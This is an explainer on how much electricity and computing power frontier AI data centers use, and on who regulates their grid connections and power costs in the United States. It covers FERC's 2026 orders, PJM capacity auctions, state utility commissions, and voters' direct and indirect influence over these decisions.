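# Who controls the computing power and electricity of frontier AI companies, and what say voters have

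## How much power do frontier AI companies use, and who must approve it?

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI, a part of SpaceX). The models they can build depend heavily on computing power, or compute, which runs on electricity. The biggest computing sites can now draw as much electricity as a large city. In the United States, no single authority decides how much compute or electricity such a company may have. Local governments decide how land is used, utilities and state regulators control most of the electricity supply, federal regulators oversee the long-distance grid, and the companies themselves make the decisions about chips. Voters elect some of these decision-makers but don't vote directly on most of the decisions.

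### From the chip to the power line

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines a data center as a facility that houses and runs large computer systems. Ordinary data centers store email, bank records and video. An AI data center differs mainly in its chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform trillions of calculations per second. Nvidia is the main seller of GPUs, and Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Operators mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks the size of a large refrigerator, and wire the racks together so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

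That job is either training, in which a model learns patterns from a huge body of data, or inference, in which the finished model answers users. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an explainer from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ calculations, which would take everyone on Earth about 400 million years at one calculation per second each. Experiments and abandoned models use many times as much compute as the final training run, so a company still needs electricity after a model is finished.

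Dense packing makes the chips run hot. Pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates on the servers, and the coolant passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors. Ostrovsky reports that less than half of an AI data center's electricity goes to the chips, and cooling uses a good part of the rest. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA), a single server rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households by 2027. By the IEA's figures, a traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI site can draw more than 100. Companies therefore cannot simply install AI chips in old buildings with old grid connections.

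Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that builders can take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, but the electrical side often moves more slowly. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, along with memory chips and advanced chip packaging. A company that waits a year for a power line is holding up equipment worth far more than the line, so whoever controls grid connections has more leverage than the price of a connection would suggest. That leverage is limited because electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies can afford to build their own gas plants when the grid is slow. xAI once brought a 140-megawatt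 data center online in 122 days that way.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is the total amount of electricity the site uses over a period. A 1 GW site running at full power uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) in an hour and 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), over the 8,760 hours of a year. Grid planners care most about power because lines and plants must be able to meet the year's highest demand. Annual energy use determines how much fuel the plants burn and most of a household's electricity bill.

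Take a site of 1.4 GW, the size of OpenAI's project in Saline Township, Michigan, and suppose that it runs on average at 80% of capacity:

1.4 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 9,800 GWh, or 9.8 TWh a year.

Ostrovsky estimates that an average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or roughly 10,500 a year. Dividing the total electricity use by household use gives about 930,000 households.

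The 80% is the weakest figure in this calculation. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that servers busy with training run at 80% of their computing capability. But it also estimates that data centers use only around 50% of the grid capacity they have requested, because developers ask for spare capacity to cover failures and maintenance. A gigawatt figure in a press release may describe the computing hardware alone, the whole site with its cooling, or the grid connection the developer has requested, and the three can differ a good deal. If the 1.4 GW is the size of the grid connection and the site uses half of it, the answer drops to 6.1 TWh, or about 580,000 households.

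### How much in total, and where

The world's data centers used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, to about 485 TWh, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Electricity use at data centers that specialize in AI grew by 50% in the same year. The IEA expects all data centers to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

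The share is much larger in the United States. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. The 1.4 GW site at 80% would use about a twentieth of that amount. The study's central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of national consumption, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. That range leaves out some uncertainty. The model is based on forecasts of chip shipments and does not account for whether the grid could power the chips, and the central case also assumes that every custom AI chip, such as Google's, ends up in the United States. In early 2025, the IEA projected only about 430 TWh for the country in 2030. Figures for the recent past are less disputed. US electricity demand rose by 2% in 2025, and the IEA estimates that data centers accounted for about half of the rise.

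All these totals include ordinary data centers. AI alone used "only a few percent" of American electricity in mid-2026, Ostrovsky writes, well below the 12% used for air conditioning. But demand is uneven across the country. In Oregon, data centers went from about 3% to about 23% of the state's electricity use within a decade and accounted for 96% of the growth in power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use ...* (2026). Oregon's regulators therefore face a different problem from those in states with few data centers.

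Power use is even more concentrated at single sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware. With cooling and other overheads, a whole site's peak demand is about 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. Epoch AI estimates the figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should become the largest in 2028, at about 2,263 MW. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months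 since mid-2024.

The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, faster than the record for power, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. For the same reason, Colossus 2 ranks first in computing capacity although New Carlisle has more power. Electricity is a workable proxy for compute, but a limit on a site's power would only briefly limit its compute.

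### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most. These companies are called hyperscalers because of the scale of their data centers. The estimate is based on sales of five makers' chips and misses some owners, so the increase is more certain than the exact share.

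OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while Google's and Meta's AI laboratories use chips that their parent companies mostly own. Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU from 2022. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

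OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power. Its capacity tripled during 2024, from about 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW, and reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at that point, and that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half. The rest served other cloud customers, advertising systems, smaller developers and Chinese firms, among others.

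It is harder to hold a company to account when one company owns a data center and another uses it. The applicant before a town board may be a property developer or a cloud company, with the AI company as a tenant. The user can also change. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis and trained its own models there, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user.

### How electricity reaches the site

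Wholesale electricity is sold for resale. The owner of a power plant sells it to a utility, often through a market run by a grid operator such as PJM, whose territory stretches from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. Retail electricity is sold to the customer who uses it, whether a family or Meta. Transmission lines carry bulk power at high voltage over long distances, and local distribution lines carry it at lower voltage to streets and buildings.

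Broadly, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, and the states regulate retail sales and local distribution. Large data centers complicate this division because they buy electricity at retail but often connect directly to the transmission system. Each state has a utility commission that sets the prices regulated utilities may charge.

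Those prices reflect the cost of generating and delivering electricity, and a data center can raise or lower them, the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026). If a utility has spare plants and lines, a big new customer spreads their fixed costs over more sales, and prices can fall. If the utility must build more, prices rise unless the regulator makes the data center pay for the plants and lines it needs. Even households that never use the data center therefore have a stake in the terms of its power supply.

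### What a new site needs

Developers pursue several of these steps at once, but the rough order is:

1. **Land and zoning:** the town, city or county government, usually through its elected board or council.
2. **Grid connection:** the local utility, together with the grid operator where the new load affects the transmission system.
3. **Power contract:** the utility and the customer, usually subject to approval by the state utility commission.
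4. **Air and water permits:** the state environmental agency or a local air authority, largely under federal standards, and the local water supplier.
5. **Chips:** Nvidia and the other sellers, which choose their customers; a purchase for use inside the United States needs no public license.
6. **Money:** the company's directors, lenders and investors, plus a legislature or local government if the project seeks a tax break.

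Nearly every line has exceptions. As of 2024, Mississippi did not require its commission to approve special contracts between utilities and data centers, according to Latham & Watkins. A company that generates its own electricity on site can avoid much of the second and third steps, which makes the air permit more important. Some AI laws impose duties above a compute threshold (a set number of training operations), but these fall on the model's developer, not on the buyer of the chips.

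Lenders have grown more important as the largest technology companies' capital spending has exceeded what they can fund themselves. That spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise another 75% in 2026.

Every public body on the list rules on one site, contract or permit at a time, and none rules on how much compute a company has in total. A refusal can stop a project in one county, but the company can then try another county or state.

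### Direct and indirect channels

A direct channel is a vote that either decides the matter or fills an office whose main task is to decide it. A referendum on whether to rezone farmland for a data center is direct. So is the election of utility commissioners in states such as Georgia, because the commissioners' main job is to regulate utilities.

An indirect channel puts at least one more step between voters and the decision. In Michigan, voters elect a governor, who appoints the three members of the utility commission to staggered six-year terms, and the commission decides on the power contract. A voter who dislikes a contract can vote against the governor, but that vote also affects policy on schools, taxes and abortion, and a new governor must wait for seats to fall vacant. At FERC, the president nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them.

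Elections for a town board or county commission are an indirect channel by this definition, but they come close to being direct. The members vote on the rezoning themselves, but they also run the roads and the budget, so the channel is indirect even in a year when the data center is the main issue. Speaking at a public hearing or filing comments with a regulator may change an official's mind, but it is neither a direct nor an indirect channel because it is not a vote.

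## What can the federal government decide about data-center electricity?

Since October 2025, the main federal dispute over data-center electricity has been about connecting very large retail customers directly to the interstate transmission grid, a step that falls between FERC's authority and the states'.

### The line Congress drew in 1935

In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not set the price of electricity that a local company sold across the border to a Massachusetts utility. No federal agency could set it either, and Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935. The Act gave what is now FERC authority over wholesale sales and interstate transmission, and left most of the rest, including power plants, to the states. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to the grid operator PJM, says the commission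 has jurisdiction only over matters Congress has given it.

A utility or grid operator that wants to change its tariff (its published prices and conditions) files the change under Section 205 of the Act. FERC accepts it if the terms are "just and reasonable" and not unduly discriminatory. Under Section 206, FERC can act on its own initiative, but it must find that the existing tariff fails that test before it can impose a replacement.

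FERC's authority also varies by region. Most of Texas has its own grid, and the Act leaves wholesale sales on that grid to the state. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, is largely outside FERC's rate regulation. Of the three largest AI sites in November 2026, only Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is in the territory of a grid operator that FERC regulates. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is in TVA territory, and OpenAI's Abilene site is on the Texas grid.

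### Why a large customer's connection is disputed

When a family moves into a new house, state law governs the whole process of getting electricity service. A large data center is also a retail customer, but connecting it directly to the transmission system may require new lines that customers in several states help pay for. Congress wrote no separate rule for such a connection.

Precedent leaves the extent of FERC's authority unsettled. FERC has had standard rules for connecting power plants since 2003, and it has regulated connections for wholesale buyers. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld its authority over transmission that retail customers buy separately from their electricity. Most retail customers, however, buy electricity and its delivery as a package from a utility, and FERC has generally left those sales to the states. *FERC orders grid operators to promptly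 revise or justify interconnection rules*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, notes that FERC had historically avoided claiming jurisdiction over the connection of customers.

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to change its approach. A 1977 law lets the secretary propose a rule and require FERC to consider it, but the commissioners make the decision. Wright argued that FERC already had jurisdiction over large customers connecting directly to interstate transmission. He proposed federal terms for sites of 20 MW or more. Developers would pay standard deposits, grid operators would study new customers together with new power plants, and each customer would pay 100% of the grid upgrades it made necessary.

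The best argument for federal authority is that the costs cross state lines. A state that welcomes data centers gets the tax revenue and construction jobs, while customers elsewhere on the same regional grid help pay for lines and power plants. Developers also ask several utilities to supply power for a single project, and no state commission can see the requests filed in other states. The duplicate requests inflate forecasts and can lead utilities to build lines for customers who never come. FERC could also adapt its existing rules for generators, since a large data center strains a transmission line much as a large power plant does.

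State regulators answered that a data center is a retail customer regardless of its size, and that Congress left retail service to the states. Their association pointed to steps that state commissions were already taking on large loads. Mark Christie, who chaired FERC in 2025 after 17 years as a Virginia regulator, also objected to federal control over retail customers' connections. PJM (2025), a grid operator, warned that a uniform process would bring its own costs and delays, possibly including delays to new power plants. It said the process must include the local utilities, which own and understand the equipment.

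The states seem to have the better reading of the statute on the connection itself, because it is hard to separate from the retail service it makes possible. The federal government has a much stronger case on the costs that spread through a regional grid. FERC settled on roughly this division.

### The orders of June 18, 2026

FERC did not adopt Wright's proposal, which drew more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties. Instead, it issued six orders under Section 206, one for each grid operator it regulates. The operators are PJM, the Southwest Power Pool, and those of the Midcontinent, California, New England and New York. Each had 60 days to either defend its existing tariff or explain what changes would fix the problems FERC had identified.

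When a large load such as a data center asks for service, the grid operator or a transmission owner studies whether the grid can handle it and determines which lines and substations need upgrades. The cost of the upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. Because the study directly affects those rates, FERC concluded that it has exclusive authority over how grid operators carry out such studies. It claimed no new authority over the connection itself and wrote that it need not settle that question "at this time".

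It also named three matters that the states will continue to regulate:

- the specific terms of retail sales to large loads;
- which companies may make retail sales within the state, including to data centers;
- the siting and construction of the large-load project.

The orders would still change a lot for developers. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It wanted studies to take 60 to 90 days, while some operators were taking about nine months, according to White & Case. Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee, meet stricter conditions as the study advanced, and disclose similar requests they had made elsewhere. A data center willing to cut its use when the grid is strained could get a new kind of service and perhaps avoid some upgrades.

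FERC also proposed agreements to protect other customers from having to cover the cost of lines that go unneeded if a data center never arrives. The transmission customer would commit to a minimum payment, backed by collateral. But that customer is usually the local utility. A data center can be the transmission customer only where state law or a voluntary offer from the transmission owner allows it. When the utility is the customer, the state's retail tariff determines whether it collects the money from the data center or from households.

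FERC had already divided federal and state authority in the same way in December 2025, in a case about data centers built beside power plants in PJM. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* recounts that several parties argued that parts of these arrangements fell under state authority. FERC asserted its authority over the generator's connection to the grid. But it left the states exclusive authority over how utilities divide the resulting costs among retail customers, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026).

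The June orders fell short of the Trump administration's wishes but put grid operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC had not dealt with how PJM divides the cost of grid upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

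FERC did not promise to stay within these limits. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped that the narrower approach would reassure the states, but Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC had not yet used its full transmission authority and said "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced". FERC also kept Wright's original proposal open for regions without a grid operator, which include much of the Southeast and the West. The orders also have legal weaknesses. Most of the evidence came from the general debate over Wright's proposal, and White & Case considers it an open question whether that record can support a finding against a particular operator's tariff.

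### Who runs a grid operator?

The orders left the first draft of the new rules to the grid operators. PJM, the largest, serves all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. It is a private organization with more than 1,000 members, mostly companies that generate, transmit, trade or distribute electricity. The members elect its board from candidates nominated by a committee. In May 2025 they voted out two board members, including the chairman.

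PJM's members vote in five sectors of equal weight: generation owners, transmission owners, electric distributors, other suppliers and end-use customers. Households are represented mainly by state consumer advocates, who share the end-use sector with large industrial customers. State utility commissions have no vote, but they advise PJM through an association and can argue against its proposals at FERC. States have more influence in the Southwest Power Pool, where a committee of state regulators has a formal role in dividing transmission costs.

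In November 2025, PJM's members voted on a dozen proposals for handling large loads such as data centers, but none won the required two-thirds majority. The board then chose a plan itself in January 2026. On the same day, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states jointly published demands that PJM buy power from new plants under 15-year price guarantees, charge the cost to utilities whose new data centers had neither brought their own supply nor agreed to cut their use, and keep a cap on prices. The governors had no vote on any of these measures, but PJM and FERC extended the price cap within months.

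In July 2026, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, warned that the commission would impose changes to PJM's governance if PJM failed to adopt its own by September. *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026) reports broad support for a more independent board and for more state influence. A more independent board would be freer from the companies it oversees, but no more accountable to elected officials. A stronger role for the states would give governors and their appointees some of the control.

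### From a capacity auction to a household bill

PJM's capacity market affects even voters who live far from any data center. Besides paying for electricity as customers use it, PJM pays power plants to promise that they will be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak, adds a reserve and buys that much capacity at auction. Every winning plant receives the same price, roughly that of the most expensive offer PJM needs to accept. New demand therefore raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including the part that serves households.

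The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25. It rose to about $270 the next year and has been above $320 ever since. PJM (2026) gives the current limits as a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, which FERC extended in April 2026 to limit price swings while PJM works on broader reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). In the auction of July 2026, for the year starting in June 2028, PJM bought 138 GW for $16.4 billion, EUCI, an energy training company, reports. That matches the cap almost exactly:

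138,000 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion.

Even at that price, PJM fell 6.8 GW short of its target. It had fallen 6.6 GW short in the previous auction, as FERC (2026) noted in June.

PJM forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that the three auctions for 2025/26 to 2027/28 would have cost $23.1 billion, or 49%, less without existing and forecast data centers, if everything else had stayed the same. The true effect may be smaller, because low prices would probably have led some owners to close plants. However, the price cap lowered the estimate. PJM calculated that the price for 2027/28 would have been about $530 without the cap, instead of $333.

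Suppose a household draws 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 MW, at the hours when the region's demand peaks. Its share of the capacity cost is then roughly:

- at $28.92: 0.003 × $28.92 × 365 ≈ $32 a year;
- at $325: 0.003 × $325 × 365 ≈ $356 a year.

The difference is about $27 a month. Households whose utility owns power plants, as in much of Virginia and West Virginia, pay less of it because the utility also receives the higher price for those plants. Elsewhere, households pay most of the cost through their bills.

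A state commission can do little to stop it. The Supreme Court held in *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986) that once FERC has approved a wholesale price, a state must treat it as a reasonable cost when setting retail prices. A commission can still ask whether the utility should have bought its power elsewhere, and PJM lets a utility leave the auction if it secures enough capacity for all its customers, which is hard to do in a shortage. States can also pay for new power plants, but they can't override the auction price. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new plant a different price from the one it earned in PJM's auction.

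Elected officials have had more success by pressing PJM and FERC directly. The price cap began with a complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, whose settlement with PJM led to the first version in 2025. Voters can therefore influence capacity prices indirectly through their governor, but this depends on the governor's bargaining strength, and the state still cannot set the price itself.

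### PJM's plan and FERC's refusal

If PJM cannot find enough power plants, it could in principle refuse new data centers or cut their power before other customers'. Its market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could turn away large loads it could not serve reliably. RTO Insider reports that FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, saying it was already considering the issues in other cases.

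In a plan filed on August 13, PJM (2026) then proposed instead that new large loads bring new generating capacity or accept supply cuts during shortages. Companies could meet the capacity requirement by contracting for new plants or storage. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would also exclude new large loads without their own supply from the calculation of how much capacity PJM buys, starting with the auction for 2029/30. That would have addressed the price problem directly, because households would no longer be competing with those data centers for the same plants.

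PJM's plan tried to respect the states' role by having PJM tell each affected zone how much demand to cut, while states and local distributors decided how to spread the cuts among customers (Data Center Frontier, *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*). FERC still rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). *FERC Denies Plan That Would Shield Energy Customers* (Douglas, 2026), a report for West Virginia's public broadcaster, presents the decision as a loss for the ordinary customers whom the plan would have protected.

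The decision leaves the problem largely to the states, but they are poorly placed to solve it alone. A state may be able to require its own utilities to cut power to data centers first. If Ohio does so and Virginia does not, only Ohio's data centers are interrupted under the rule, while the whole region benefits from the extra supply. A state that acts first also risks losing investment to its neighbors. FERC's restraint preserves the states' legal authority, but that authority may not be enough to protect their customers without a regional agreement.

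The governors' other demand, a special purchase of power from new plants, led to a dispute over who should pay. PJM initially sought 6,800 MW under 15-year contracts and planned to take offers from September 30. According to Energy-Storage.news, the plan would have left state regulators and utilities to make sure that data centers paid rather than households. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase. Swett called the situation a "mess" (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

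By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That is less than a tenth of the original target. PJM also uses such forecasts to set its capacity purchases, so expected data centers can raise household bills even if they are never built. The lowered forecasts strengthen the case for making developers disclose duplicate requests and put up money before their projects are included in a forecast.

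Grid operators filed their main answers to the June orders on November 16, close to the last date FERC's timetable allowed with a full 90-day extension. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). That is far longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind, although it also covers the power plants. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the plans as distinct, so developers may continue to face different rules in each region. The June orders give other parties 30 days to respond, until mid-December 2026.

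### Emergency orders, federal land and the TVA

In an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity without waiting for FERC or a state. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. The department then renewed the order every 90 days, and FERC let the grid operator spread the costs over customers in several Midwestern states. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department authorized grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic to call on backup generators at data centers. Emergency orders can keep electricity available for data centers or draw on their backup generators, but they don't determine whether a company may build a data center.

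The federal government can choose sites for data centers on its own land. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its properties for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Local zoning has much less force there, so communities lose one of their main ways to stop a project. But a company that leases federal land and buys electricity from an ordinary utility will generally still need terms that the state's regulators accept.

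Tennessee is different because the TVA generates the electricity, runs the transmission grid and regulates the prices of the local utilities that buy from it, roles that are separate elsewhere. The president nominates its board and the Senate confirms it. In November 2024 the board approved 150 MW for xAI's first Memphis data center. FERC has no authority to make such a decision about a single company's power supply. Neither local voters nor Tennessee's utility commission had a vote on it.

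### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could go much further than FERC has. The limits on FERC come from a statute, which Congress can change. Under its constitutional power over interstate commerce, Congress could probably set national terms for connecting data centers to the grid and override many state and local restrictions.

The federal government can already override states on some transmission lines. FERC can approve a line that a state has rejected or failed to decide on within a year, but only in a corridor that the Energy Department has designated as being of national interest. This power does not extend to the data center that the line serves. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding such laws, but exempted state rules on data-center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.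 The separate dispute over AI safety laws has therefore not removed towns' zoning power.

The House of Representatives has passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, but it is not yet law. The bill would require state regulators to consider a federal standard for protecting other customers from data-center costs, though they could keep their existing rules. Congress has used this method since the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). Such a requirement can still matter, because it forces regulators to examine the question and gives consumer groups a chance to submit evidence.

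Proposals for a national moratorium go furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers until Congress enacts safeguards. Supporters say a national pause would stop companies from moving a rejected project to another county or state. Opponents argue that it would send investment abroad and weaken the United States in its competition with China. Congress has not enacted a moratorium.

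## What can a state decide?

Some states have gone further than Congress. In 2026, the governors of New York, Texas and Oregon each temporarily halted some approvals for data centers. States have a more lasting influence through their utility commissions, which decide what a utility may build and which of its customers pay for it.

### What a utility commission does

An investor-owned utility is a for-profit company with a state-granted monopoly on delivering electricity in its territory. Its customers cannot take their business elsewhere, so a commission controls its prices and its larger investments. CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, a study from New York University, describes how this old form of regulation has come to affect AI. The researchers interviewed commissioners and commission staff in 12 states and examined how commissions had handled data centers. They identify five powers:

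- Rulemaking: the commission writes general rules for utilities, for instance on what a large customer must disclose before it gets a connection.
- Rate setting: it approves the prices and conditions for each class of customers.
- Permitting: it decides whether a utility may build a power plant or a major line.
- Planning: it reviews the utility's forecasts of demand and its plans for meeting them, often decades ahead.
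- Advising: it gives lawmakers and governors technical advice on energy policy.

A commission uses all of these powers on the utility, so it affects the data center only indirectly. It can ask whether a new substation is necessary, whether the price is fair and whether the grid will stay reliable, but it has no legal basis for asking whether the model a company plans to train is safe or useful. Utilities in regulated states also have a duty to serve any customer in their territory, as the energy lawyer David Moeller writes in Power Magazine's *Power, Policy, and Scale*. A commission therefore has much more say over the terms on which a data center gets power than over whether it gets power at all.

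Scott Babwah Brennen, who co-wrote the New York University study, called utility commissions "important, if indirect, regulators of AI" in an interview for Pluribus News' *Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators*. He seems right that commissions affect where companies can add compute and how fast, but a commission has no control over what companies do with the electricity once they have it.

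Commissions work much like courts. In a contested case, outside parties such as consumer advocates, environmental groups and large companies can see the utility's evidence, question its witnesses and file their own testimony. The losing side can appeal to a judge. A commission can also approve some requests without a contested case, which lawyers call ex parte approval. Michigan's commission approved the power contracts for OpenAI's site in Saline Township this way.

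Even in a contested case, the utility has an advantage over the commission's staff. The Federation of American Scientists notes that utilities have more data about their own systems than anyone else, while commission staff have small budgets and many cases at once. The commission also has to rely largely on the utility's own books. Federal auditors found that the utility FirstEnergy had mislabeled lobbying expenses tied to political corruption and charged them to customers, and no one had detected this in a state rate case.

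### Who pays for a new power plant?

A utility asks for new prices in a rate case. It first adds up how much money it needs each year:

annual revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × value of its plants and lines).

The utility's profit comes from the last term. The utility can therefore earn more by building more, and a large data center gives it a reason to build.

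The commission then divides the total among classes of customers, usually households, businesses and industry. The guiding principle is cost causation, under which each class should pay the costs it causes. This is easy to apply to a line that serves a single factory, but hard to apply to a power plant that everyone uses at different hours. According to *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a review from Harvard Law School, every party brings a study that supports a lower share for itself, and there is no objectively correct method for choosing among them.

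State utility commissions have to decide who pays when a utility needs more reserve capacity, a question that data centers have made more pressing (Glosser, 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*). Utilities keep some generating capacity in reserve above the highest demand they expect. A new data center raises that demand, so the utility must also add to the reserve. The data center creates the need for the extra reserve, but the reserve makes the supply more reliable for everyone.

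The risk to households is easiest to see with round numbers. A utility spends $2 billion on plants and lines for one data center, and recovering that money takes $240 million a year. The utility sets the data center's price to cover the whole amount at full use. The data center then uses, and pays for, only half of what it ordered. If the utility collects the rest from a million households, each of them pays:

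($240 million − $120 million) ÷ 1,000,000 = $120 a year.

A minimum bill reduces this. If the data center has to pay for at least 80% of its order, whatever it uses, it pays $192 million, and each household pays:

($240 million − $192 million) ÷ 1,000,000 = $48 a year.

In practice, shops and factories would share the shortfall with households. The commission could also make the utility's shareholders absorb part of it, but only if it found the spending imprudent, meaning unreasonable given what the utility knew at the time. A utility that relied on a plausible forecast can usually recover its money even if the forecast was wrong. A minimum bill also doesn't help if the company that owes it goes bankrupt. Each household would then face the full $240 a year, so commissions increasingly ask for collateral as well.

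### Special contracts and hidden subsidies

Most customers pay a standard price, but some very large ones negotiate a special contract with the utility. In many states, the commission has to approve that contract. Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings on data-center rates, 40 of which concerned special contracts. They found that commissions frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis and rarely rejected one.

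This is partly because hardly anyone argues the other side. Commissions routinely let utilities keep the terms confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate what a contract might cost them. A consumer group that takes part spends a lot of money on a case that affects its members only later and indirectly, when the utility asks for a general price increase. Commissioners are also reluctant to block an investment that the governor has already announced.

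Martin and Peskoe suspect that utilities use this secrecy to offer data centers discounts and recover the money from everyone else. Their most direct evidence comes from a case that didn't involve a data center. Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities, gave a big customer a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a new competitor. Internal documents showed a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The documents became public only because the competitor sued Duke in federal court.

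Households can also pay for data centers without a secret contract. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, in part because of data-center growth in Virginia. It assigned about half the cost to utilities in Virginia and about 10% to those in Maryland. State commissions decide how each utility divides its share among customers, and Maryland's three investor-owned utilities charge an average of 66% of transmission costs to households. Maryland households would therefore pay roughly $330 million of the construction cost, although they did little to create the need for the lines. A commission could assign more of the cost to data centers, but Martin and Peskoe found that commissions seldom change the formulas.

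The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted $4.4 billion of transmission connections for data centers in PJM states in 2024 whose costs utilities were passing on this way to all their customers. That is the construction cost, which utilities collect over decades. At the 12% a year in the example above, they would collect about $530 million annually. Data centers pay part of that through their own transmission charges, so the subsidy is smaller, but the estimate doesn't show by how much.

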